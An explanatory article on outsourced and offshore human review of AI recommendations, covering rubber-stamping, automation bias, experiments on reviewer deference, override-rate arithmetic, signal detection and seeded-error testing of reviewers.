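# Outsourced and Offshore Human Review of AI Recommendations

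## What is outsourced or offshore review of AI recommendations?

In human review of AI recommendations, a person approves, rejects or answers the output of an automated system. The output may be a fraud flag, a risk score, a proposed fine or a driverless car's request for guidance. Banks, online platforms, transport companies and governments all use human review, usually because a wrong output could make somebody lose money, a job or a benefit. In outsourced review, a separate firm (the contractor) supplies the reviewers to the organisation that uses the AI (the client). In offshore review, the reviewers work in a different country from the people the decisions affect, whoever employs them.

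People in this field use "AI" loosely. Some well-known failures of human review involved software that only compared records by fixed rules, but the people checking its output had much the same task as people checking a neural network's.

### One payment, from score to appeal

In a hypothetical case, a plumber in Leeds sends £4,200 to a supplier she has never paid before, at 11 p.m. on a Friday in January. Her bank's fraud model scores every payment from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning fraud is more likely, and it gives this one 0.87. Payments that score below the bank's threshold of 0.80 go straight through, while the software holds all others and recommends blocking them.

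Somebody at the bank chose that threshold months ago, and that was the first point at which a person could affect what happens to the plumber. If it had been set at 0.90, she would have noticed nothing. The threshold also limits what reviewers can catch, because a real fraud with a score of 0.75 never reaches them. Filters in actual use can remove nearly all cases. In Queensland, Australia, where AI examines roadside photographs for phone and seatbelt offences, the software removed 98.7 per cent of 208.4 million assessments in 2024 before any person looked, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025).

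The plumber's payment joins a queue in Manila, where a contractor's staff review the bank's cases. If the threshold results in 2,000 held payments a day and 20 reviewers share them, each reviewer gets 100 cases in an eight-hour shift, or 4.8 minutes per case without breaks. If a manager lowers the threshold to 0.70 and held payments double with no new reviewers, that falls to 2.4 minutes, and the review gets worse even though its procedure hasn't changed. A backlog can also block the money before anyone opens the case if the bank cancels every payment that has been in the queue for twelve hours.

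A reviewer in Leeds opens it at 11.40 p.m. His screen shows the score, the model's reasons (new payee, late hour, large amount) and ninety days of account history. It does not show the supplier's invoice, and he cannot phone the plumber, so the screen's design in effect determines which mistakes he can find.

The reviewer in Manila has less than five minutes to block the payment, release it or escalate it to the bank's own fraud desk. He blocks it. This is the check the bank means when it tells customers that a person checks its AI. Analysts who review transaction alerts for the US cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase do a fuller version of the same job. According to a Coinbase job advertisement, they investigate each alert, write up what they found, decide whether to escalate and take feedback from a quality team.

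The software logs his name, the time and a reason code. The entry doesn't help the plumber that night, but anyone who later checks whether reviewers ever disagree with the model will need it. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says organisations should log each override and the reviewer's reasons for it.

On Saturday morning the plumber rings the bank and emails the invoice, which settles the matter. An employee in Leeds, the first person in the chain to see it, releases the money within ten minutes. The reviewer in Manila could have changed the outcome only by releasing the money or escalating the case. People he will never meet set the threshold, the staffing and what he sees on his screen.

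### Four kinds of review

The reviewer in Manila was giving approval before action, which means the AI proposes something and nothing final happens until a person agrees. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that real-time oversight of this sort is potentially the most consequential, because the person can still step in before the output takes effect. The "action" is the one the AI recommends, and the event being judged may be long past. A driver in Queensland has already held the phone when an officer looks at the photograph, but the fine is issued only after the officer approves it. Approval can still come too late to prevent harm, as it did for the plumber, whose money was stuck from the moment the model scored it.

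In other systems, the software starts the exchange by sending a question to a person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the US company's driverless taxis send a request to a remote agent in ambiguous situations, and that the car's software can use or reject the advice. The agent sees only the cases in which the software registers a difficulty, and so doesn't see errors that the software makes with confidence. The EDPS warns that even a system that detects high uncertainty may have no way to hand the case to a person.

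Review on appeal begins when the person affected contests a decision. That person can supply evidence that earlier reviewers didn't have, such as a plumber's invoice, but only if they learn of the decision, know they can contest it and have time to do so. A job applicant whom a model ranks last may never learn that there was a decision to appeal.

Sampling happens after cases close. A quality team picks some of them, makes a new decision on each and compares the results. Most of the people concerned gain nothing directly, since nobody reopens the cases outside the sample. The client gets an estimate of how often the AI and its reviewers are wrong, provided the team samples from the right set of cases. A bank that samples only held payments, for example, learns nothing about the frauds that fell below its threshold. The ICO expects organisations to record the sampling method, the sample size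 and the error rate they will tolerate.

### Who employs the reviewer, and where the reviewer sits

The review in the plumber's case was both outsourced and offshore, but review can be one without the other. According to the law firm De Clercq's summary of Uber's account, a specialised team of Uber's own employees checked drivers whom its software suspected of fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a note on the drivers' lawsuit, places that team in Kraków. *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* (Ahmad, 2026) describes how Cognizant, an IT services company, moderated content for Meta within the United States, at a centre in Arizona, before leaving the work in 2020. Waymo oversees its agents in the Philippines through what it called "vendor partners" in a letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026).

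| | Same country as the people affected | Different country |
|---|---|---|
| **Client's own staff** | Officers of the Queensland Revenue Office, who decide on phone and seatbelt fines | Uber's Risk team in Kraków, which checked fraud signals about drivers who later sued in Amsterdam |
| **Contractor's staff** | Cognizant's moderators in Arizona, when they judged posts by Americans for Meta | Waymo's agents in the Philippines, who advise cars on American roads |

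Whether a review is offshore depends on where both the reviewer and the person whose case is reviewed are, so a single office can fall in both columns. A moderator in Arizona is in the same country as an American who posts a video but offshore from a Brazilian who does. One decision can also pass through more than one cell. In Queensland, the camera supplier carries out an "initial human review for accuracy" before the state's officers see a photograph, according to the transport minister's answer to Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025).

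The distinction between who employs reviewers and where they work matters most when a review fails. An outsourcing contract can set reviewers' targets and the time they have per case. Working offshore can involve another legal system, a slower connection or unfamiliar road rules. Reviewers may also approve AI recommendations too readily, whether they are in-house or outsourced, domestic or offshore. Anyone who finds more errors at an offshore contractor than in a domestic in-house team can't tell whether the employer or the location caused them, because both differ.

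### Rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approving recommendations without an assessment that could have changed the outcome. Suppose that 95 of every 100 blocks the bank's model recommends are correct. A flawless reviewer approves those 95, and a reviewer who clicks "block" without reading approves all 100. Both agree with the model nearly all the time, but only the flawless reviewer makes an assessment that could change the outcome.

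The EDPS similarly distinguishes meaningful oversight, which improves the quality of decisions, from oversight that is a formality or symbolic gesture. Its standard is somewhat higher, because a reviewer who studies every case but often gets it wrong fails the test without having rubber-stamped anything. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" from the researcher Wagner for decisions in which a person is present but the system's recommendation determines the outcome.

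The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: the reviewer needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to use her own judgment, and intentions that fit the role. An employer can remove any of these through ordinary management, without misconduct by anyone. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

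Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, lacked a different condition. Software compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff had the authority and understanding to stop a wrong notice, but internal policies and performance targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy. Many employees processed them without proper review.

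The reviewer in Manila fits the same pattern. Suppose he may release a payment only if he sees documentary evidence that it is genuine, but his screen never shows documents and his instructions do not require him to escalate a case like the plumber's. However carefully he reads the account history, he has to approve every such block. The contractor meets its targets, and the bank has a person's name in its log. Extra steps do not necessarily help either. Uber said that two employees had to agree before it closed a driver's account, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal saw no evidence of much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to both WageIndicator and Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions.

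### Why clients buy review

The obvious reason to send review abroad is lower wages. Fortune (2025) described TaskUs, an outsourcing firm based in Texas, as moving technology companies' customer support to "cheap labor markets". Customer support is different work from checking an AI, but lower wages save money in both cases. Ahmad gives another reason for outsourcing. Work that depends on context, such as content moderation, is hard to supervise and carries business risk, and technology companies use large suppliers to manage that uncertainty.

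Clients also use offshore reviewers because of time zones. When the plumber pressed "send" at 11 p.m. in Leeds, it was 7 a.m. in Manila, so the bank got a reviewer on an early shift instead of paying for a night shift at home. Waymo gives "24/7 operations worldwide" as its reason for keeping teams in several countries. A contractor may also employ people who speak languages the client would struggle to recruit for, although hiring abroad can create a language requirement too. Waymo's agents in the Philippines must show upper-intermediate English, according to its letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

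Sometimes a client outsources review because it doesn't have enough staff. The law firm White & Case reports in *New York State Department of Financial Services and Coinbase reach $100 Million Settlement* that Coinbase had a backlog of more than 100,000 transaction alerts by late 2021 and allegedly hired over 1,000 outside contractors to help clear it. Few employers could recruit and train that many employees at short notice, or would want to keep them once the backlog was gone.

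The remaining reason is legal. Queensland law requires an authorised officer to adjudicate before the state issues a camera fine, according to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024). UK and EU data protection law restricts solely automated decisions, meaning decisions with significant effects and no meaningful human involvement. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million over the deactivation of drivers' accounts, citing a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions*, a notice from its French counterpart, CNIL.

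Clients who outsource for this last reason have more trouble telling whether the contractor did the work. A bank that buys night cover soon notices if nobody answers at night, but one that buys proof of human involvement receives a name and a timestamp, which the contractor can supply just as easily when the reviewer has assessed nothing. The ICO expects clients who outsource review to check that it happens at the right stages and as directed.

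### Labelling and hidden labour

Contractors also sell services that resemble review, the largest of which is data labelling. Workers annotate images or text, or grade a model's answers, so that developers can train and evaluate the model. Thomson Reuters groups these tasks under "data enrichment" and notes that some of the workers are employees of AI developers, others work for outsourcing companies, and many take piecework on gig platforms. The same firm may sell both labelling and review. A labeller's mistake may make a future model slightly worse, whereas a reviewer's mistake affects the person whose case is being decided, such as a plumber who doesn't get her money on Saturday. The two services overlap when a client uses reviewers' decisions as training data, and the ICO warns that careless reviewers can introduce new errors into an AI system.

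Another related practice is hidden labour, in which people secretly perform a task that a company sells as automated. These workers have no AI recommendation to check, so questions about overrides and automation bias do not arise. The problem is that the customer has been misled. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a service relies on hidden labour or on human review, as remote help for driverless cars shows. Waymo maintains that its cars resolve most of their own requests before an agent answers, which would make the agents advisers. If the cars could hardly move without those answers, calling them driverless would overstate what they can do. Knowing how often people step in would help to settle the question, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies questioned refused to disclose it.

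## Why do reviewers approve what the AI recommends?

The reviewer in Manila never saw the plumber's invoice, which is enough to explain his mistake. Other reviewers have the evidence and still approve wrong recommendations. The EDPS describes an experiment in the journal *Radiology* (2023) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with an AI's suggestion of how suspicious the image looked. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists of every experience level.

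Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when available evidence contradicts it. According to the EDPS, people defer most readily when a system works on complex or specialised data, because they feel unqualified to contradict it. They also worry about the consequences of overriding a system that turns out to be right. A reviewer who wrongly overrides the system has made a mistake alone, rather than repeating one the software made.

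Anchoring also pushes reviewers towards the AI's recommendation, but it doesn't depend on trust in machines. People who see somebody else's answer before they form their own tend to end up close to it. If the reviewer in Manila opens a case and sees a fraud score of 0.87, the new payee and the late hour look like signs of fraud. Without the score, he might have seen a small business paying a bill after closing time. Most experiments on AI advice can't separate the two effects, because the recommendation comes from a machine and also comes first. But the effects need different remedies. Having reviewers record a judgement before they see the recommendation removes the anchor but doesn't reduce their trust in the machine.

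Automation bias is harder to establish outside the laboratory. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool, and treats this as a classic case of automation bias. It may be, but frequent agreement isn't enough to show it, because officers would also have agreed frequently with a tool that was usually right.

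### Rare errors

Reviewers also miss errors because they are rare. The best evidence is from visual search, in which people look for a target in a cluttered picture. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

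People seem to search differently when targets are rare. Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that they demand stronger evidence before they report a target and give up sooner on pictures that seem empty. They therefore miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. Some of the misses are hasty, and people can catch them if they get a chance to correct their last answer.

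The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Because the test cases arrived slowly, only about 1 per cent of the images read in that period contained cancer, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half of the images contained cancer, and missed 12 per cent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed.

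The two settings differed in more than rarity, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this, but would expect people to try harder when they believe the patients are real. They also note that the effect persisted in earlier laboratory work even when people could look at each picture for as long as they wanted. Giving reviewers more time therefore does not guarantee that they will use it.

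When targets are even rarer, people can miss most of them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of the targets that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. This matters for AI review because an overall error rate can include many kinds of error, some of them very rare. A fraud model that is wrong in 5 of every 100 blocks might be wrong about tradespeople's late invoices in only one block in a thousand, and a reviewer could work for weeks without seeing such a case.

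None of these people were checking an AI's recommendations, and looking for a tumour in an image is a different task from deciding whether a payment is genuine. But reviewers are also searching for something, the model's mistakes, which become rarer as the model improves. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that as AI systems become more reliable, organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee them well. A better model may still lead to fewer wrong decisions overall because it makes fewer errors, but the bank can't assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of them.

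Some evidence comes from recruitment. *Human, Algorithm, or Both* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) summarises an earlier study by Dell'Acqua, who described recruiters as "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they performed worse than inexperienced ones.

### Experiments on deference

A large experiment by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals would stop a discriminatory AI. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) concluded that they did not, though the result is more complicated than that.

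The researchers began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who played applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants did as many sums as they could in five minutes and decided how much of an invested loan to return to the lender. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. A "generic" model used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

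Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Roughly a third worked without AI, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's grades. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done. The researchers told those with the generic model that it used gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

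This warning made no visible difference, as the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. With the generic model, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against both women and Italians. With the fair model, the gender bias disappeared but a nationality bias remained.

Yet the professionals didn't follow either model closely. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the shorter paper on the same experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, participants picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The paper calls this algorithm aversion, or reluctance to take a machine's advice, and reports observing no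 automation bias.

Both findings can be true. A model that slightly but always favours men will hardly change any one decision, but it will shift the total over thousands. The JRC's own unit has stressed both findings. The EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while the EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. The shift in the total is the relevant measure of whether human review removes discrimination from an AI's output, and in this experiment review did not remove that shift.

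The participants stood to earn only a few euros, and no manager would ask them about their overrides. In real jobs they might well behave more cautiously. The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants afterwards. These interviewees saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and expressed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they got no feedback on whether decisions had turned out well.

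*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment by researchers at Harvard Business School and elsewhere, examined another influence, the AI's written explanation. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social enterprises. In 2024, 72 experts and 156 community screeners judged whether 48 entries to a health competition should advance to the next round. Some screened without AI. Others saw a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, either alone or with a written rationale.

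Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. When the AI gave a rationale for its recommendation, screeners agreed with it 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, and expertise didn't reduce this effect. The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria, which screeners could check against the application. A likely reason is that they have nothing to check a subjective judgement against, so a fluent paragraph is more persuasive. Lane and colleagues caution that the model generates the rationale in the same way as the recommendation, and that the rationale gives no real insight into how the model reached its answer.

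More agreement with the AI on subjective criteria doesn't necessarily mean worse judgement, because those criteria have no agreed right answer. But a later paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports some evidence that written explanations may increase the rejection of unconventional entries with high potential. Mouse-tracking data showed that screeners who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for failing an entry overrode the AI more often. Closer attention may lead to more overrides, or screeners who already had doubts may have clicked more.

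In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts registered disagreement with 44 per cent of the wrong ratings and 10 per cent of the correct ones. They caught 29 per cent of the mistakes that were two points out and 55 per cent of those that were four points out. The experts could therefore tell good ratings from bad to a useful degree, but they let through more than half of the planted mistakes, even though their task was to check the AI.

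Reviewers can also notice a mistake without acting on it. The *EduPanel* experts revised their own ratings in 17 per cent of cases where the AI was right and 21 per cent where it was wrong. This small gap suggests that a client can't tell from the number of revisions how many errors its reviewers noticed. It doesn't prove that the experts gave in to the AI, because keeping one's own rating is sometimes the correct response to a bad recommendation.

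### Distrust and sensible agreement

Automation bias doesn't fully explain why reviewers approve AI recommendations, because reviewers don't always agree with the machine. The JRC's participants ignored recommendations from their models, and most earned significantly less than they would have by following either model every time. In another study that Kaya and Bogers cite, recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than recommendations from an AI.

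Distrusting the model can also cause harm. Suppose the bank's model is right about 95 of every 100 payments it blocks, and a reviewer working without it would judge 85 of the same 100 correctly. If he ignores the model, he makes 15 mistakes where the model makes five. Some of his mistakes release fraudulent payments, and customers lose their savings. This reviewer is right to agree with the model most of the time.

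The bank needs him to tell which five are wrong, and people seem to be poor at this where it would help most. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a system that answered questions itself when it was confident and sent the rest to people. The AI had correctly answered only 46 of the 122 test questions it sent on, so a person who always agreed with it would have been right 38 per cent of the time. But people who saw the model's answers adopted wrong ones more often than not. Showing them the model's top two answers made them much more accurate on questions the AI had got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on those it had got wrong.

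This result should worry anyone who plans to save money by sending only the difficult cases to human reviewers. The plan depends on reviewers using their own judgment in those cases, and they do so less when they can see the AI's recommendation.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Kaya and Bogers's study of Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters look for candidates to contact about vacancies. Since 2023, the recruiters have first seen a list of AI recommendations, which they can use or skip before searching the database themselves. Across 58,765 vacancies, the AI's lists were less fair in terms of gender than the lists recruiters made without it. Recruiters who engaged with the recommendations and then did their own search produced the fairest lists.

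The recruiters chose when to look at the recommendations, often according to how hard a vacancy seemed, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed in ways that affected the result. Two differences from the JRC's experiment probably matter too. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters, whereas the JRC showed gender on the screen. Jobindex recruiters also have to build a list rather than just accept or reject one, so their work takes effort whatever the AI has suggested. Kaya and Bogers found that outcomes were fairer when recruiters deliberated more.

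### Time per case

People rejected some recommendations in all of these experiments. Reviewers in workplaces can come much closer to approving everything, partly because of ordinary working conditions such as limited time. A reviewer can approve a recommendation after reading the score, but rejecting it takes longer because he has to find a reason. When a manager cuts the time per case, approvals get quicker and rejections get harder to justify, even if the reviewer's opinion of the AI hasn't changed.

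Skilled people look for shortcuts even without a quota. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers who supervise AI coding agents. The developers found the code difficult to review, and some treated passing automated tests as a guarantee that it was correct, although broken code can pass its tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers settle for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 worked for the researchers' own employer, Microsoft, and interviews can't show how many faults the developers missed. But even these heavy users of the technology, working in well-resourced organisations, didn't read everything.

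The best-known allegation about review time concerns the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, which compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures Cigna covers for that condition. When the two don't match, the system marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs off. According to internal records that ProPublica described, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

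At that rate, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time. Doctors may not have looked at every claim even that briefly. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials together, which would leave no time to open a patient's file. If this is accurate, it is rubber-stamping in the strict sense, but we can't tell from it how many of the denials were wrong. The insurer may well not have to pay a claim with mismatched codes.

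Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that matches codes without AI, speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and denies nobody care because the review happens after treatment. The review doesn't prevent treatment, but a patient whose claim is denied may have to pay for it. As with other rule-based software, whether PxDx counts as AI matters little for the doctors' role.

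Cigna members brought a class action in a federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. A ruling at that stage decides only whether the allegations would amount to a legal wrong if they were true, not whether the doctors reviewed the insurance claims.

### Screens that favour approval

The design of the review screen can encourage approval, just as a short time limit can. The EDPS notes that many systems give automation priority over manual input, and that the controls for intervening may be slow or unclear. If approving takes one click and rejecting requires filling out a form, an unsure reviewer has a practical reason to approve, whatever they think of the AI.

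The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool recommends what officials should do next about people who face removal from the country. The Guardian reported in November 2024, based on documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, that officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation but not if they accepted it. Privacy International argued that this encouraged officials to rubber-stamp the tool's recommendations. The Home Office described the tool as rules-based software that helps to prioritise work, and said that a person remains responsible for each decision.

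Requiring reviewers to explain rejections can be well meant, and it fits the ICO's advice on logging overrides. But it gives reviewers a reason to approve if approvals need no comparable explanation. A reviewer who overrides the AI 20 times in a shift must then write 20 explanations, and a manager can later question each one. The form's design can't show how often Home Office officials approved recommendations they would otherwise have rejected.

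Reviewers can rubber-stamp recommendations even when their work is neither outsourced nor offshore. Cigna's doctors worked for Cigna. The Home Office's caseworkers are civil servants who decide about people in their own country, and the same is true of the advisers in Polish job centres and the Australian officials who sent out Robodebt notices. A bank that brings its fraud review home from Manila to Leeds but keeps the same screen, the same five minutes and the same rule about documents should expect much the same approvals.

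## How can real review be told from rubber-stamping?

Suppose the bank wants to know whether its reviewers in Manila are doing any good. Its software logs every decision, so it probably already has the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change. They overrode 30 of the last 10,000 blocks, or 0.3 per cent. A rate that low could mean that the reviewers are rubber-stamping, or that they are carefully checking a very good model.

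### What the override rate leaves out

The override rate depends on three quantities. Let e be the AI's error rate, d the catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject or correct) and f the false override rate (the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly reject or change). Some overrides catch errors and others spoil correct recommendations, so:

override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

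The decisions that are still wrong after review include the AI's mistakes that reviewers let through and the new mistakes that reviewers make:

error after review = e·(1 − d) + (1 − e)·f

The second formula assumes that a reviewer who rejects a wrong recommendation then makes the right decision. That assumption is safe when the only choices are to block or release a payment, but less so when the reviewer must work out a new amount or write a new answer. Here are three queues of 10,000 cases each, with rounded counts.

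| | Queue A | Queue B | Queue C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate (e) | 2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Catch rate (d) | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| False override rate (f) | 0.1% | 0% | 2% |
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 50 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 20 | 30 | 120 |
| False overrides | 10 | 0 | 196 |
| **All overrides** | **30** | **30** | **316** |
| **Wrong decisions after review** | **190** | **20** | **276** |

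The bank can't tell the reviewers of queue A from those of queue B by their override rate, because both teams override 30 recommendations. The reviewers of queue A miss nine out of ten errors, and a third of their overrides are mistakes. Those of queue B catch most of the errors and never override a correct recommendation.

Queue C's reviewers make the bank's decisions less accurate, although overriding ten times as many recommendations might look like diligence. They leave 2.76 per cent of decisions wrong, compared with 2 per cent if the bank had no reviewers. They catch the same share of errors as queue B's reviewers, but correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly rejecting even 2 per cent of the correct ones adds more errors than the reviewers catch.

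Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f. For queue C, the false override rate would have to be below about 1.2 per cent. This limit gets lower as the model gets more accurate. If the model's error rate fell to 0.5 per cent and the reviewers still caught 60 per cent of errors, the limit would be 0.3 per cent.

These sums count all mistakes equally, which the bank might not want to do. A missed error leaves a genuine payment blocked, but a false override releases a fraudulent one, and a customer may lose her savings. If the bank gave more weight to false overrides, queue C would look even worse.

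The override rate is more useful when the client has a separate estimate of the AI's error rate. Catching an error requires an override, so queue A's reviewers, who made 30 overrides, caught at most 15 per cent of the AI's 200 errors. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, recommends comparing the two rates and argues that somebody who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't reviewing it. That conclusion is fair after 10,000 cases but not after one shift of 100, because at an error rate of 0.5 per cent there is a 61 per cent chance that the shift contained no errors.

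An override rate that matches the error rate does not show that reviewers are doing well either. If 200 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and reviewers catch 100 of them but wrongly reject 100 correct ones, the override rate will be 2 per cent, the same as the error rate. There will still be 200 wrong decisions, as many as before the review. To show that its reviewers improve decisions, as the EDPS expects of meaningful oversight, the bank needs to know d and f, but its log contains neither.

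### Ability and readiness to reject

A reviewer's catch rate can rise because the reviewer has become better at recognising errors or is rejecting more recommendations. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory*, it applies to any judgement based on imperfect evidence, such as whether a medical test indicates disease or a defendant is guilty. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it for human oversight. The paper distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error given the evidence they perceive.

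We can model a reviewer as forming an impression, in each case, of how likely the AI is to be wrong. Wrong recommendations usually look more suspicious than correct ones, but some correct ones look suspicious too. Sensitivity measures the average difference in how suspicious the two groups look. Response bias is how suspicious a recommendation must look before the reviewer rejects it. A reviewer who lowers this threshold catches more errors but also makes more false overrides, even though he is no better at telling the two groups apart.

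The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which is different from the catch rate d. In the simplest version of the theory, d′ = z(d) − z(f), where z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. Queue A's reviewers have a d′ of about 1.8 and queue C's about 2.3. Queue C's reviewers are therefore better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but they leave more wrong decisions because they reject too readily. If they kept the same ability but required enough evidence before rejecting to lower their false override rate to 0.1 per cent, their catch rate would fall to about 22 per cent, and 1.66 per cent of decisions would be wrong instead of 2.76 per cent.

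Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured both quantities in face recognition. They showed 801 untrained people 12 pairs of photographs each. Nine pairs showed two different people whom a commercial algorithm would have wrongly matched at one of several security settings, and three showed the same person twice. The participants didn't see the algorithm's decision, so automation bias couldn't affect their answers.

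At the loosest setting, participants accepted fewer than 10 per cent of the false matches. At the strictest, they accepted more than 20 per cent, and their d′ fell from 1.81 to 1.24. A stricter setting leaves fewer false matches, but those that remain pair people who look very alike. The untrained participants still caught nearly 80 per cent of the false matches, but they also rejected a third of the true ones. Edakoth and colleagues note that the unusual mix, with three false matches for every true one, may have encouraged people to answer "different". In a working queue where nearly every match is correct, rejecting a third of the true ones would be disastrous.

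At the experiment's strictest setting, the share of false matches that people accepted varied nearly twofold among four algorithms of similar accuracy. To compare reviewers in Manila with reviewers in Leeds, the bank therefore has to give both teams errors from the same model.

Even then, low sensitivity may not be the reviewers' fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, lists poor training, badly designed interfaces and too little time among the things that stop people from noticing problems.

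Some errors can't be counted until the client defines them. Langer and colleagues apply the theory to unfair recommendations as well as inaccurate ones, and point out that this requires choosing a standard of fairness. Until the client chooses one, nobody can calculate a catch rate for unfairness, because the same override can be a catch under one standard and a false override under another.

### Seeded errors

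The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to add cases with known wrong recommendations to the queue and count how many the reviewers reject. Waiting for natural errors takes much longer. If the AI is wrong in 0.5 per cent of cases and a reviewer handles 100 a shift, the reviewer sees an average of one error every two shifts, and nobody knows which case it was. Adding two known errors per shift gives the client 50 results after 25 shifts.

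Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes software that inserted fake threats into X-ray images and recorded each screener's response, so that the US aviation regulator could judge security teams. The technique, called threat image projection, is now common around the world. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns at once whether the image was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) explains that at many airports, under EU rules, screeners who miss too many fake threats must retrain and pass an exam before screening again.

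The best evidence that such scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 728 screeners at a European airport, who saw about 1.2 million seeded images over four years. It compared their scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who found more of the fake threats also tended to find more of the real items. But screeners overall found a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so the seeded test was better at ranking screeners than at predicting how many real threats they would stop.

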